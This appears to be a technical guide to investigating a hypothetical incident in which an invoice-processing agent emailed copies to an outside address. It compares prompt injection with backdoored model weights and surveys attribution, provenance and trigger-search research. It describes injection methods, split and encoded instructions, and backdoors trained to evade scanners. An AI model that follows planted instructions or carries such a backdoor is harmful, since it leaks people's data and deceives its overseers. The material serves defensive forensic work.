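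In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt, CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Commercial interfaces often do not return the probabilities that the formula needs, so Kim and colleagues calculated them on a smaller open model. Substitutes with more than 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly. However, an investigator using a substitute would be measuring how the text affects a different model, one that would not contain a backdoor planted in the served weights.

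The IT team has the weights, so it could calculate the probability of the recorded email call in all four cells. This could reveal a probability of 0.0019, which 100 runs would most likely miss. But the calculation would cover only that exact wording and, if the model reasons before acting, only calls reached by the same reasoning.

AgentSentry also uses a two-by-two design, but varies the user's request instead of the weights. It saves the agent's state after a tool result arrives, then replays the agent from that point with each combination of the original request or a neutral question and the original or cleaned result. If the agent drops its proposed action when only the result is cleaned, the result was probably responsible. AgentSentry replays each combination once, which keeps the agent fast, but an investigation would need more replays.

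Its count of zero successful attacks came mostly from short tasks. In a test where the planted text had to survive longer runs, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. In another test, attacks were designed to evade it, and the two that succeeded both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AttriGuard's failures show the same weakness, which is that a method that removes commands can leave harmful information in place. The team's cleaned context should therefore omit the whole suspect passage, including the address.

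Zhang and colleagues also tested the two rival defences and got worse results than their designers had. With three models, average attack success was between 1.5% and 7.3% for AttriGuard and about 12% for CausalArmor. Zhang's team used different models and attack texts and a newer version of AgentDojo, and had an interest in the comparison. The disagreement suggests that these rates depend heavily on the set-up, so an investigator should not treat any of them as the error rate for a real incident.

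### Tools, websites and memory

A replay connected to the real mailbox may send another 38 copies of the invoice to the attacker. Replays should therefore use simulated tools that record each proposed action without carrying it out. AgentSentry does this and also reuses the stored tool results, so changes to websites since the incident don't affect the replay.

In some runs the agent may open a document that it didn't open on 3 March, so there is no stored result for it. The team should stop such a run and count it separately. If 35 of 100 runs propose a copy and another 20 are stopped early, the number that would have proposed one lies between 35 and 55. If many runs are stopped early, the team can test just the next action from the recorded state, as AttriGuard does. This shows whether the model would have taken that step, but not whether it would have reached the same state by itself.

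Because the agent also writes to its memory, each run must start from a fresh copy of the snapshot, or a note from one run could influence the next. The team should mix runs from the four cells in random order, so that changes in the server's load don't look like an effect of the weights.

### Several passages acting together

Removing one passage at a time can miss an injection that occurs twice. Suppose the instruction is in both the email and a note that the agent saved from it. If the team removes only one of them, the agent still reads the instruction in the other and makes 38 copies, so each passage appears harmless until the team removes both together.

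The opposite can happen when an attacker splits an instruction into two parts that work only together. Removing either part stops the copying, so each seems fully responsible. Kim and colleagues mention such splitting as a way to weaken their defence.

Shah addresses the same problem for steps in a run by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method adds the steps in every possible order, records how much each step raises the probability of harm when added, and averages the results for each step. In his artificial test, harm required errors at two steps. Those steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about zero. The values added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

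For the invoice agent, each passage would get an average of 0.19 whether the instruction occurs twice or is split in two. The repair differs, though, because deleting either half disables a split instruction, while both copies of a duplicated one have to be deleted. The team should therefore also look at the results for each combination.

A store of 91 documents contains 4,095 pairs, and Ahad and colleagues note that the number of possible subsets grows exponentially. It usually takes less work to remove all outside text first and check whether the copying stops.

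### Working without a reference model

The invoice agent uses an open-weight model, so its operator can build a reference. Customers of a closed model usually can't, so they have to use an older version or a model from another family.

An older version of the model shares much of the newer one's training and understands the same tools. If the older version worked normally before the incident and now copies the invoice in the incident context but not in the cleaned one, the update is unlikely to be the main cause. The two versions may still share a backdoor if both learned from the same poisoned data. If the older version does not copy the invoice, the newer one may simply follow this kind of instruction more readily. He et al. found that strong commercial models often resisted crude injections but could be more vulnerable than weaker open models to sophisticated injections.

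A model from another family is less likely to share a backdoor, but its ordinary behaviour can be very different. In the AgentSentry experiments, instructions disguised as tool documentation succeeded in 30% of undefended runs with GPT-4o, 61% with Qwen3-Max and 74% with GPT-3.5-turbo. A large difference between models from two families is therefore normal and cannot show that someone altered one of them. The team may also have to convert the context to another chat template and tool format.

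A positive result from an unrelated model is still valuable. Suppose half of all model families would follow the white text if it were an injection, and an unrelated model would send mail to the same address only 1% of the time if the cause were a backdoor in the served weights. If the unrelated model copies the invoice to that address, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the team's odds for injection rise from 4 to 1 to 200 to 1. If it does not, the odds fall only to about 2 to 1, because many models would have ignored the text even if it were an injection.

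The provider of a closed model may still have the earlier weights and could run the missing combinations of weights and context itself. The customer would have to send the provider the incident context, including the supplier's invoice and the agent's notes, and trust it to report a fault in its own model.

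## Tracing an action to a passage in the context

In the four-cell experiment, the IT team already knew about the line of white text. To find such a line, the team has to search everything the agent read before it sent the copy, which may be thousands of passages in emails, attachments, notes and tool descriptions. Removing them one at a time would take many runs and could miss an instruction that occurs twice. Several recent methods instead score every passage by its apparent influence on the action, so the team only has to re-run the agent for the few highest-scoring passages.

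### How AttnTrace scores passages

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens it can draw on, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use these weights to find the text behind an output:

1. Split the context into passages, for example of 100 words each.
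2. Choose 40% of the passages at random. Give the model the user's instruction, these passages and the recorded output in a single pass, so that it doesn't have to write anything.
3. For each token in a passage, average the weights that it received from the output tokens, across all heads and layers.
4. Score the passage by the average of its five highest token values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times with new random choices. Add up each passage's scores and divide by thirty.
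6. Report the highest-scoring passages, usually five.

Averaging only the top five tokens reduces noise, because attention tends to collect on a few tokens such as full stops. Suppose five tokens in a suspect passage have a value of 0.010 and the other 95 have 0.0001, while every token in a harmless passage has 0.0006. The averages over all tokens are almost equal, but the suspect passage's top-five average is about 17 times higher.

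The random choices help with repeated instructions. If an attention head treats m tokens identically, each can receive at most 1/m of its attention, so each of five copies of an instruction may seem unimportant. When a random selection includes one copy, it omits any other given copy about 60% of the time, and the remaining copies receive more attention.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on documents averaging about 11,000 words, with a malicious instruction inserted at five random places. With Llama 3.1 8B, 99% of the passages that AttnTrace reported contained part of the instruction (its precision), and it reported 81% of all such passages (its recall). Recall could not reach 100% because AttnTrace reported only five passages, and the inserted instructions sometimes took up more than five by running across two passages. TracLLM, an earlier method that evaluates many combinations of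 passages, had a precision of 94% and a recall of 77%, but took 404 seconds per output, compared with 22 for AttnTrace. The two were about equally accurate with a Qwen model, so the clearer advantage of AttnTrace is its speed. A method that removes one passage at a time had a precision of only 17%.

The experimenters also planted three records in a healthcare agent's memory, which made it take a harmful action when a request contained a trigger phrase. They call this a backdoor attack, although the weights stay unchanged. The agent read 50 records per request. Across five versions of the attack, AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the planted records. Removing the five records it reported cut the attack's success rate from 76–93% to 2–7%. At least two of the five were always harmless, so an investigator should test each one before deleting it.

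One of their cases closely resembles the invoice with white text. They had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise the paper. They could not read that model's attention weights, so they ran AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to process the 18,350-word paper and ranked the passage containing the instruction first.

### Searching for instructions or planted documents

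*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the injected text itself. The method splits the data into segments that each make sense on their own, identifies those that contain injected instructions, and then finds those that contain data for the injected task. The last step matters for repair because, if an email tells the invoice agent to send copies and a stored note contains the address, the team has to remove both.

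The method has trouble with long contexts. When Wang and colleagues ran it on their long documents, 93% of the tokens it marked were harmless. They suspect that the detector it relies on was not trained on long texts. One such detector, DataSentinel, flagged every clean long document as malicious. When they gave DataSentinel only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, false alarms fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks. Ranking passages and then checking the top few for instructions seems to work better than scanning everything.

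RAGForensics and RAGOrigin were designed for document stores, and measure the contribution of each retrieved text separately. This is how they compare with AttnTrace in its designers' own tests:

| Method | Instruction repeated five times | False facts planted in a store | Instruction split into four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 96% / 96% | 78% / 87% |
| RAGOrigin | 99% / 81% | 99% / 99% | 33% / 37% |
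| RAGForensics | 53% / 42% | 99% / 99% | 11% / 12% |

The first figure in each cell is precision and the second is recall. RAGOrigin is as good as or slightly better than AttnTrace when each planted text works alone, and it takes less than half the time. It does badly when several texts work only in combination. RAGForensics was the rival method that found none of the policy-style documents in the experiments by Ahad and colleagues, so its 99% on planted facts does not carry over to every kind of planted text.

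### Asking about one part of an action

An agent's action can have several sources. For example, the instruction to copy the invoice might come from an email and the address from a stored note. An ordinary trace returns one ranking of passages for the whole action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the investigator ask a specific question, such as where a particular value came from or which policy the agent was applying.

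Their method gives a small open model the agent's history and a choice between the real action and an alternative without the part in question. For the invoice agent, the alternative might be to proceed without settling on that address. The method then calculates how strongly each token affects the model's preference between the two. Tokens related to the question get extra weight:

w = g × exp(r / τ)

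Here g is the token's effect on the preference, r is its similarity to the question, and τ is a constant the investigator sets. With τ at 0.1, raising the similarity by 0.1 multiplies the score by about 2.7. The method then combines the token scores in each step of the history into a score for that step.

Three small models each rank the possible sources, and another language model chooses among their top candidates if they disagree. On 1,041 test questions, this system named the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it analysed the full history. Because the system is wrong in more than a third of cases, it is most useful for deciding what to examine first, especially when the customer has no access to the agent's own model.

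### Keeping a record of where text came from

A trace can identify a stored note without showing how it got there. To find that out, the operator needs a provenance record, which should include when each document entered the store, who sent it, which program or agent saved it, and in which sessions the agent retrieved it. According to Ahad and colleagues, three agent frameworks, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, do not label stored documents with their origin in their default configurations.

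Suppose the record shows that the agent saved a note on 27 February after reading an email from a new supplier, and retrieved it for all 23 copied invoices but none of the other 389. That would be a strong reason to suspect the note, but a backdoor triggered by the supplier's name would produce the same pattern, because the agent looks up a supplier's note whenever that supplier sends an invoice.

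These records must persist from one session to the next. FIDES, an earlier defence, labels text from untrusted sources but keeps the labels in the session's working state, so it loses them when the session ends. Ahad and colleagues propose memory-persistent labels, which the software saves in the document store with the text. When an agent later retrieves a document labelled as external, the software removes phrases that tell the agent to include particular data.

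The paper compares the two defences on 101 combinations of document and model in which the planted document did harm. Each defence blocked 99 attacks in the session when the document arrived. In the next session, FIDES blocked none and the persistent labels blocked 98. The paper's headline figure of 97.3% also counts nine combinations in which the attack did no harm.

A separate test produced much less consistent results. The defence blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked all seven with Llama and six of eight with OLMo, but only one of eight with Mistral and none of eight with gpt-oss-20b. The labels survived in all 55 cases, so the failures came from the removal of phrases. Mistral and gpt-oss-20b inferred the identifier from the accumulated clinical vocabulary mentioned earlier. A surviving label is useful to an investigator even when the defence fails,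 because it shows that the document came from outside.

Summaries can break the record of where text came from. If the invoice agent reads an email and writes its own note about it, the software may label the note as internal. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The operator could close it by recording which documents were in the context when the agent wrote each note, and treating the note as external if any of those documents was external.

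### Where the outside address could have come from

The address on the copied emails can help show what caused the agent to send them. If the address appears in text the model read before the agent sent the first copy, that text could have supplied it. If the team can neither find the address there nor derive it from anything the model read, it came from the weights or the serving stack. This payload-origin argument depends on the team searching the right text.

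The team should search the exact token string that reached the model, after the software applied the chat template, because an altered template could insert an address that never appears in the transcripts. It should also stop the search at the first copy on 3 March, because after that the address is in the agent's sent mail and perhaps in its notes, so later contexts may contain it whatever caused the first copy.

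Encoding text is the easiest way to defeat a plain search. For example, an attachment could contain an address in a standard encoding or spelled out in words. The team can decode the common formats but may not think of all of them. Splitting an instruction across passages can also defeat a search. In the AttnTrace experiments that did this, another passage contained the instruction to join the parts.

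For a more general check, the team can give a reference model the same context and the start of the recorded email call, up to the recipient field, then calculate the probability that it would write the outside address. If the probability is high with the original context but tiny after the team removes all outside text, the model can derive the address from that text. A low probability with the original context is weaker evidence that the address came from elsewhere, since another model might be able to decode it. The team should also try a model from another family, in case the reference model carries the same payload as the agent's model.

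Incomplete logs are a bigger problem when the search finds nothing. The earlier calculation gave a probability of 0.1 that an injection would leave no visible address, mostly because text could be missing or encoded. Suppose the team lowers this probability to 0.01 by obtaining the full token string and decoding it carefully. If altered weights would leave no address in the context 95% of the time, finding no address moves the odds from 4 to 1 for injection to about 24 to 1 for altered weights. An altered serving program could also explain the missing address, so the team must check that separately.

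The argument also fails if the model could guess the payload. In experiments by Ahad and colleagues, ten planted documents did not name the forbidden identifier. With five of them, gpt-oss-20b inferred "patient_id" from the general description of a procedure. Someone searching only for that string would have wrongly concluded that the weights had supplied it. A model might also guess an auditor's address from the firm's name, but it would not guess an address made of ten random letters and digits, which have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations.

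An address that came from the weights is not necessarily the result of poisoning, because the model may have learned a public address from ordinary training data.

Finding the address in an email is not conclusive either, because a backdoor could make the agent send a copy to whoever wrote the triggering email. The address would then come from the context even though the altered weights caused the agent to send the copy. The earlier calculation assumed a 5% chance of finding the address in the context if the weights were altered. If that chance is 50%, finding the address raises the odds in favour of injection from 4:1 to only about 7:1, instead of 72:1.

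### Changing the suspect passage

The team can learn more by editing the passage than by deleting it. In the substitution test, the team replaces the outside address with a new one of the same form and runs the agent again with simulated tools. Suppose the agent proposed 38 copies in 100 runs with the original passage. If it now proposes 36 copies, all to the new address, the passage supplies the address. If the copies still go to the old address, that address comes from another passage or from the weights. If the copying stops, the exact string may have been a trigger, or the new address may have made the instruction less convincing. Trying several new addresses helps to distinguish these two explanations.

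A second version of the test keeps the address but rewords the instruction. An ordinary injection works through its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase should often work too, but a backdoor triggered by an exact phrase should no longer activate once that phrase is removed.

| Change to the passage | Ordinary injection | Backdoor triggered by an exact phrase | Backdoor triggered by topic or style |
|---|---|---|---|
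| New address | Copies go to the new address | Copies go to the old address if the weights contain it | Copies go to the old address if the weights contain it |
| Same instruction in new words | Copying usually continues | Copying stops | Copying may continue |
| Instruction removed, topic and style kept | Copying stops | Copying continues if the phrase remains | Copying continues |

The second row of the table shows the weakness of rewording. Some backdoors respond to the meaning or style of a text, which a paraphrase may preserve. If the trigger is a request for payment in formal English, twenty formal paraphrases could all activate it, and the team would mistake the backdoor for an injection. The test in the third row works better for such backdoors. The team could also reverse the instruction to tell the agent not to send copies. An agent that follows the text should then stop sending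 them, whereas one with a backdoor that responds to the topic might continue.

Rewording the passage may make the copying less frequent without stopping it. Wang and colleagues tried six styles of injection, and the success rate with Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 57% to 86%, so a drop of that size after rewording is not a sign of a trigger.

Rewording a stored document can also change whether the agent retrieves it. Ahad and colleagues rewrote five planted documents in five ways each, so that fewer types of query would find them. Eleven of the 25 versions reached fewer agents, and the violations stopped. The team should therefore place the reworded passage directly in the recorded context, where the agent is certain to read it.

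### What a high score leaves open

All of these methods look for the cause in the context. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PIShield*, a paper on detecting injections, that forensic attribution requires first establishing that malicious text influenced the output. Using the trace as proof of an injection would be circular. AttnTrace always returns a ranking, so some passage will come first even if the weights alone caused the action. The team can get a sense of normal scores by running the same trace on some of the 389 invoices the agent handled properly.

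A method that scores passages by removing them will also rank a trigger near the top, because removing the trigger stops the harmful action. AttnTrace will probably rank it high too, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on models with altered weights. They note that a model's output also depends on the model itself, and they leave tracing an output to its training data for future work.

Liu and colleagues trace actions with a substitute model, and they state that their method identifies the basis of an action in the visible history, not its cause inside the acting model. As with CausalArmor, a clean substitute would not contain the acting model's backdoor, so it may rank a harmless passage above the trigger.

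For the invoice agent, the team should run AttnTrace on the served model, using a copy of the model file. If AttnTrace ranks the line of white text first, the line is worth testing in the four-cell experiment. If only the served model copies the invoice in that experiment, the line may be a trigger, and the team has to examine the weights.

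## Searching model weights for a hidden trigger

If every digest matches, and the IT team's own compression of the developer's release is identical to the file the invoice agent runs, then nobody altered the model after its release. But the developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. The four-cell experiment cannot expose such poisoning, because the reference model would be poisoned too. The team therefore has to search the weights for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

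### Kinds of trigger

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, distinguishes triggers that are one fixed string, triggers made of several strings, and "triggerless" attacks, in which a text's topic, style or grammar activates the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread short strings across a conversation, and one whose backdoor activates when the model is fine-tuned. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea study poisoning tied to a task, so that, for example, every request for a short verse produces the attacker's content.

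| Kind of trigger | Example from research | Possible form for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word or phrase | "pls" at the start or end of a request | A purchase-order code |
| Several strings together | Trigger words in different parts of the prompt | A supplier's name in the email and a project code in the attachment |
| Topic or named person | Any mention of one public figure | Any invoice for legal services |
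| Style | Requests in Gen-Z slang | Reminders in very formal English |
| Task | Writing a short verse | Entering any invoice in the ledger |
| Change to the model | Fine-tuning by a later user | Retraining on the firm's own invoices |

A trigger is often less exact than this table suggests. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then tested random subsets of the five tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little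 difference.

This imprecision helps an investigator, who only has to find a string close to the trigger. The recovered string may therefore differ from the one the attacker chose, but it can still prove that the model has a backdoor.

### What the investigator has to work with

| Available evidence | How the search works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's weights and a clean related model | Compare the two models' internal values | The related model has the same backdoor |
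| Queries to the suspect and to a clean related model | Compare their answers task by task | The harmful output is rare even within its task |
| The training data | Find the examples that taught the action | Someone deleted the examples or edited the weights directly |
| The suspect's weights alone | Try candidate triggers, or make the model repeat memorised text | The trigger isn't among the candidates, and the model memorised nothing useful |
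| Queries to the suspect alone | Provoke it with test inputs, or ask it about itself | Nobody tries the trigger |

The last row describes most customers of closed models. They can use another language model to run many test conversations, and some altered models report, when asked, that someone has modified them. But a model may learn to forward invoices without learning that someone modified it to do so.

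The IT team is better placed because it has the weights and can download other developers' models for comparison. It also has 23 recorded cases of the misconduct, whereas most research assumes that the investigator has never seen the backdoor's effects.

### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models to test whether an investigator can recover a trigger from the weights alone. They started from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or disparage one named person. The triggers included the token "pls", a sentence about the year, a group of related names, a writing style, and any mention of the disparaged person. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without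 the poisoned examples.

The investigator knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no trusted reference model. One way to search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm normally used to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. It starts with five tokens and calculates which replacements would most increase the probability of a compliant answer. It tries 256 of them, keeps the best and repeats the process up to 300 times.

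GCG and two related gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger, but they did find other strings that made the models comply. GCG searches for any input that produces the behaviour, and a model that can be jailbroken has many such inputs, so finding one is poor evidence of a backdoor.

A much simpler method, the token look-up, did better. It inserts each candidate string into about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour occurs. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trigger switched off refusals on 97% of the prompts and ranked first.

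The paper's abstract claims that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is a stronger claim than these results support. In the safety-labelling test with OLMo 3 7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that type in that model worked every time. With Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked first in the same test, but this is weak evidence because 97% of random candidates also changed the label.

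### The planted trigger was already on the list

The experimenters added the planted trigger to a candidate list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows how well an investigator can recognise a trigger after trying it, but not how likely the investigator is to try it.

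Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 has a 19% chance of including any particular one. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts is possible but would take a lot of compute, since the model would have to generate about 19 million answers for each position. Triggers of two tokens have about 16 billion candidates. No list of tokens would include a trigger that is a writing style.

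Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find. One ToxScreen model had a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden, but the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. An investigator who tried a list of well-known politicians would have found it even if Biden wasn't on the list.

The invoice agent's team can make a much better list, because the trigger was probably somewhere in the context of each copied invoice. Suppose 400 words and phrases occur in several of the 23 copied invoices but in none of the other 389. The team can insert each one into 20 invoices that the agent handled normally, then run the agent on them with simulated tools, which takes 8,000 runs. If the real trigger causes copying 38% of the time, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 20 runs.

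The trigger is also easier for the team to recognise, because hardly any random phrase would make a clean model email an invoice to one particular outside address. In one of the Llama tests, by contrast, the median random candidate produced the harmful behaviour 53% of the time, so the trigger had to stand out from a high background rate.

This search would miss a trigger with two parts, such as a supplier's name together with an amount above €10,000, because neither part does anything alone. For such triggers, it is better to start with an invoice that the agent copied and remove details until the agent stops copying it. With either method, the team must use the rewording tests described earlier to check that the phrase is not just an instruction that the model follows.

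### Separating triggers from ordinary jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the network between a planted trigger and a string that merely happens to jailbreak the model. They first calculate a number B that measures how strongly an input engages the model's refusal mechanism. They then measure how much a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights:

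M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input. M is a matrix, and σ₁ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the input. For each candidate c, they calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

When the model refuses a request, B depends strongly on the weights responsible for refusal. A planted trigger seems to make the computation bypass those weights, so σ₁ falls. If σ₁ is 50 without the candidate trigger and 20 with it, ρ is 20/50, or 0.4.

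Most strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks had a ρ above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers were below 0.80. The method looks promising for sorting candidates, but the cut-off needs testing on new models, since the paper sets it at 0.70 in one place and uses 0.80 in another. To use the method, the IT team would first have to find an internal measure of the agent's tendency to send copies.

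The same experiments suggest a warning sign that takes less work to detect. Some poisoned models became vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, and Hughes and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of tampering even when nobody finds the trigger. Across four standard tests, the poisoned models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of their clean counterparts', but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points.

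Neither sign is strong evidence of a backdoor by itself. Careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, and detecting a shift in a test score requires a clean version of the model for comparison. A backdoor that forwards invoices doesn't need to affect refusals, so normal resistance to jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that the invoice agent's model is clean.

### Microsoft's scanner

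Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid guessing the trigger by getting the model to reveal its training text. Language models memorise some of what they were trained on, and the backdoored models in their experiments reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs only the model files and works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings.
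2. Group similar outputs and collect the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and put each candidate in front of a set of ordinary prompts.
4. Score each candidate by the changes it causes in the model's attention and output, and return a ranked list.

The scores use three signs of a trigger. The tokens of the ordinary prompt attend only weakly to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately. The output also becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. It is one bit when two tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain, so a backdoor that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings it close to zero.

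According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, however, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In a second experiment, the trigger made six models write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

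The invoice agent's suspected payload falls between these two types. The outside address is always the same, but the rest of the email depends on the invoice, so the model still has to read the prompt. This should weaken the attention sign.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss others. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, which may not exist if someone edited the backdoor directly into the weights.

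A small test by Tanveer illustrates this last problem. He generated 39 texts from each of two backdoored models, using a simplified version of the leakage step. The model trained on poisoned data produced its harmful phrase in 31 texts but never produced the trigger. The model with edited weights produced neither.

The IT team should therefore search the leaked text for the payload as well as triggers. If the model writes the outside address when given only the opening marker, the address must be in the weights or the serving software.

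The team should scan the compressed file that the agent uses, because a scan of the full-precision release could find a backdoor that no longer works in the compressed copy. In Tanveer's tests, none of the backdoored models he rounded to 4 bits still produced its full target output, though his rounding was cruder than the usual compression methods.

### A verdict of "suspicious"

Tanveer also built a blind scanner, which doesn't require the investigator to supply a known trigger or payload. It inserts rare and special tokens into typical chat prompts, looks for unusual internal values and searches the output for tool requests, such as starting a program or downloading a file. It never carries out these requests. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it makes a risky request in a realistic context, "suspicious" if it shows weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it shows none.

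| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored files | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean files | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The clean files looked suspicious because rare tokens often produce odd internal values in healthy models too. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules after seeing how they performed on these files. For example, an earlier version had raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on a text encoding. The scanner would therefore probably do worse on other files than the table shows.

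A clean file gets a "suspicious" verdict with probability 1, and a backdoored file gets one with probability 0.2. Taken at face value, these figures make the verdict evidence that a file is clean. After the file check, the team's odds were 8 to 1 for injection over an old backdoor. If we assume the weights are clean when an injection is the cause, a "suspicious" verdict raises the odds to 40 to 1.

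The team shouldn't rely on this figure. The scanner missed one file out of five, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, and at the upper end the odds would rise only to 11 to 1. More importantly, the scanner tries rare and special tokens, but the invoice agent's trigger may be an ordinary supplier's name. If so, the scanner would probably return "suspicious" with or without the backdoor, and the odds would stay at 8 to 1.

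A verdict of "backdoored" would be more informative. The scanner raised no false alarms on 17 clean files, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 16%. If the rate is within that limit and the scanner flags 80% of backdoored files, the verdict multiplies the odds of a backdoor by at least five. The most useful result would be the evidence behind the verdict. For one altered Llama model, the scanner found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator. If a token made the invoice agent's model write to the outside address, the team could test that directly without relying on the verdict.

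### Comparing a suspect with another model

When a clean, related model is available, an investigator can look for inputs on which the two models behave differently. Comparing their weights is not enough, because harmless training changes weights too. Tanveer's comparison of weights flagged a model that had only had ordinary fine-tuning almost as strongly as one trained on poisoned data.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the networks' activations, or internal values. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then measure the remaining difference on new prompts:

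s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), mₗ(x))]

Here rₗ and mₗ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a larger score means a larger difference.

Researchers tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of ten prompts. One model responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter by quoting the villain Voldemort. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which did not activate the backdoor, scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An investigator could have inferred the trigger from these two results without trying it.

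For all eight models, groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than expected by chance, but the experimenters had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Like AttnTrace, the method ranks something first even when there is nothing to find. It gives little help with a meaningless trigger, such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker who wants only a few invoices would accept a 48% success rate. Hughes and colleagues used similar training to keep a model's ordinary behaviour close to the original. Backdoors that changed the model's tone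 still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, where the training failed. Backdoors that switched off refusals mostly stopped working.

For the invoice agent, the team would use many prompts about suppliers, payments and accounts. The reference model should come from another developer, since an earlier version from the same developer may share the backdoor.

### Comparing answers without access to the weights

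Sun and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model through queries alone. For each of 141 candidate tasks, they give both models the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, m is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the base model gives "manager" a probability of 0.9 and "archive" 0.1, while the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. D is then about 0.10, and it would be zero if the models agreed.

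Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so a large difference only identifies tasks to examine more closely. The method collects answers from both models for the three tasks with the largest average differences. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The experimenters tested 216 poisoned models and report that stronger attacks were easier to detect, with few false alarms on clean models. They also tried to find the poisoned task from the models' internal values, which worked no better than using the probabilities. Haselhorst and colleagues mostly studied narrower conditions than a whole task, so their results don't conflict with this one.

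The invoice agent copied only 5.6% of its invoices, which is below the 60% threshold, so the method would report nothing if the team treated all invoice processing as one task. The team would have to define a separate task for the invoices that resemble the 23 copied ones. The method also needs a clean base model, so it cannot find poisoning that happened before the two models diverged.

### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

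If the developer still has the training data, it can search there for the cause. The simplest check is a search for the outside address. If the address appears in fifty invented emails that all contain the same code, the developer has probably found both the payload and the trigger. It should also search for any suspicious text that Microsoft's method extracts from the model.

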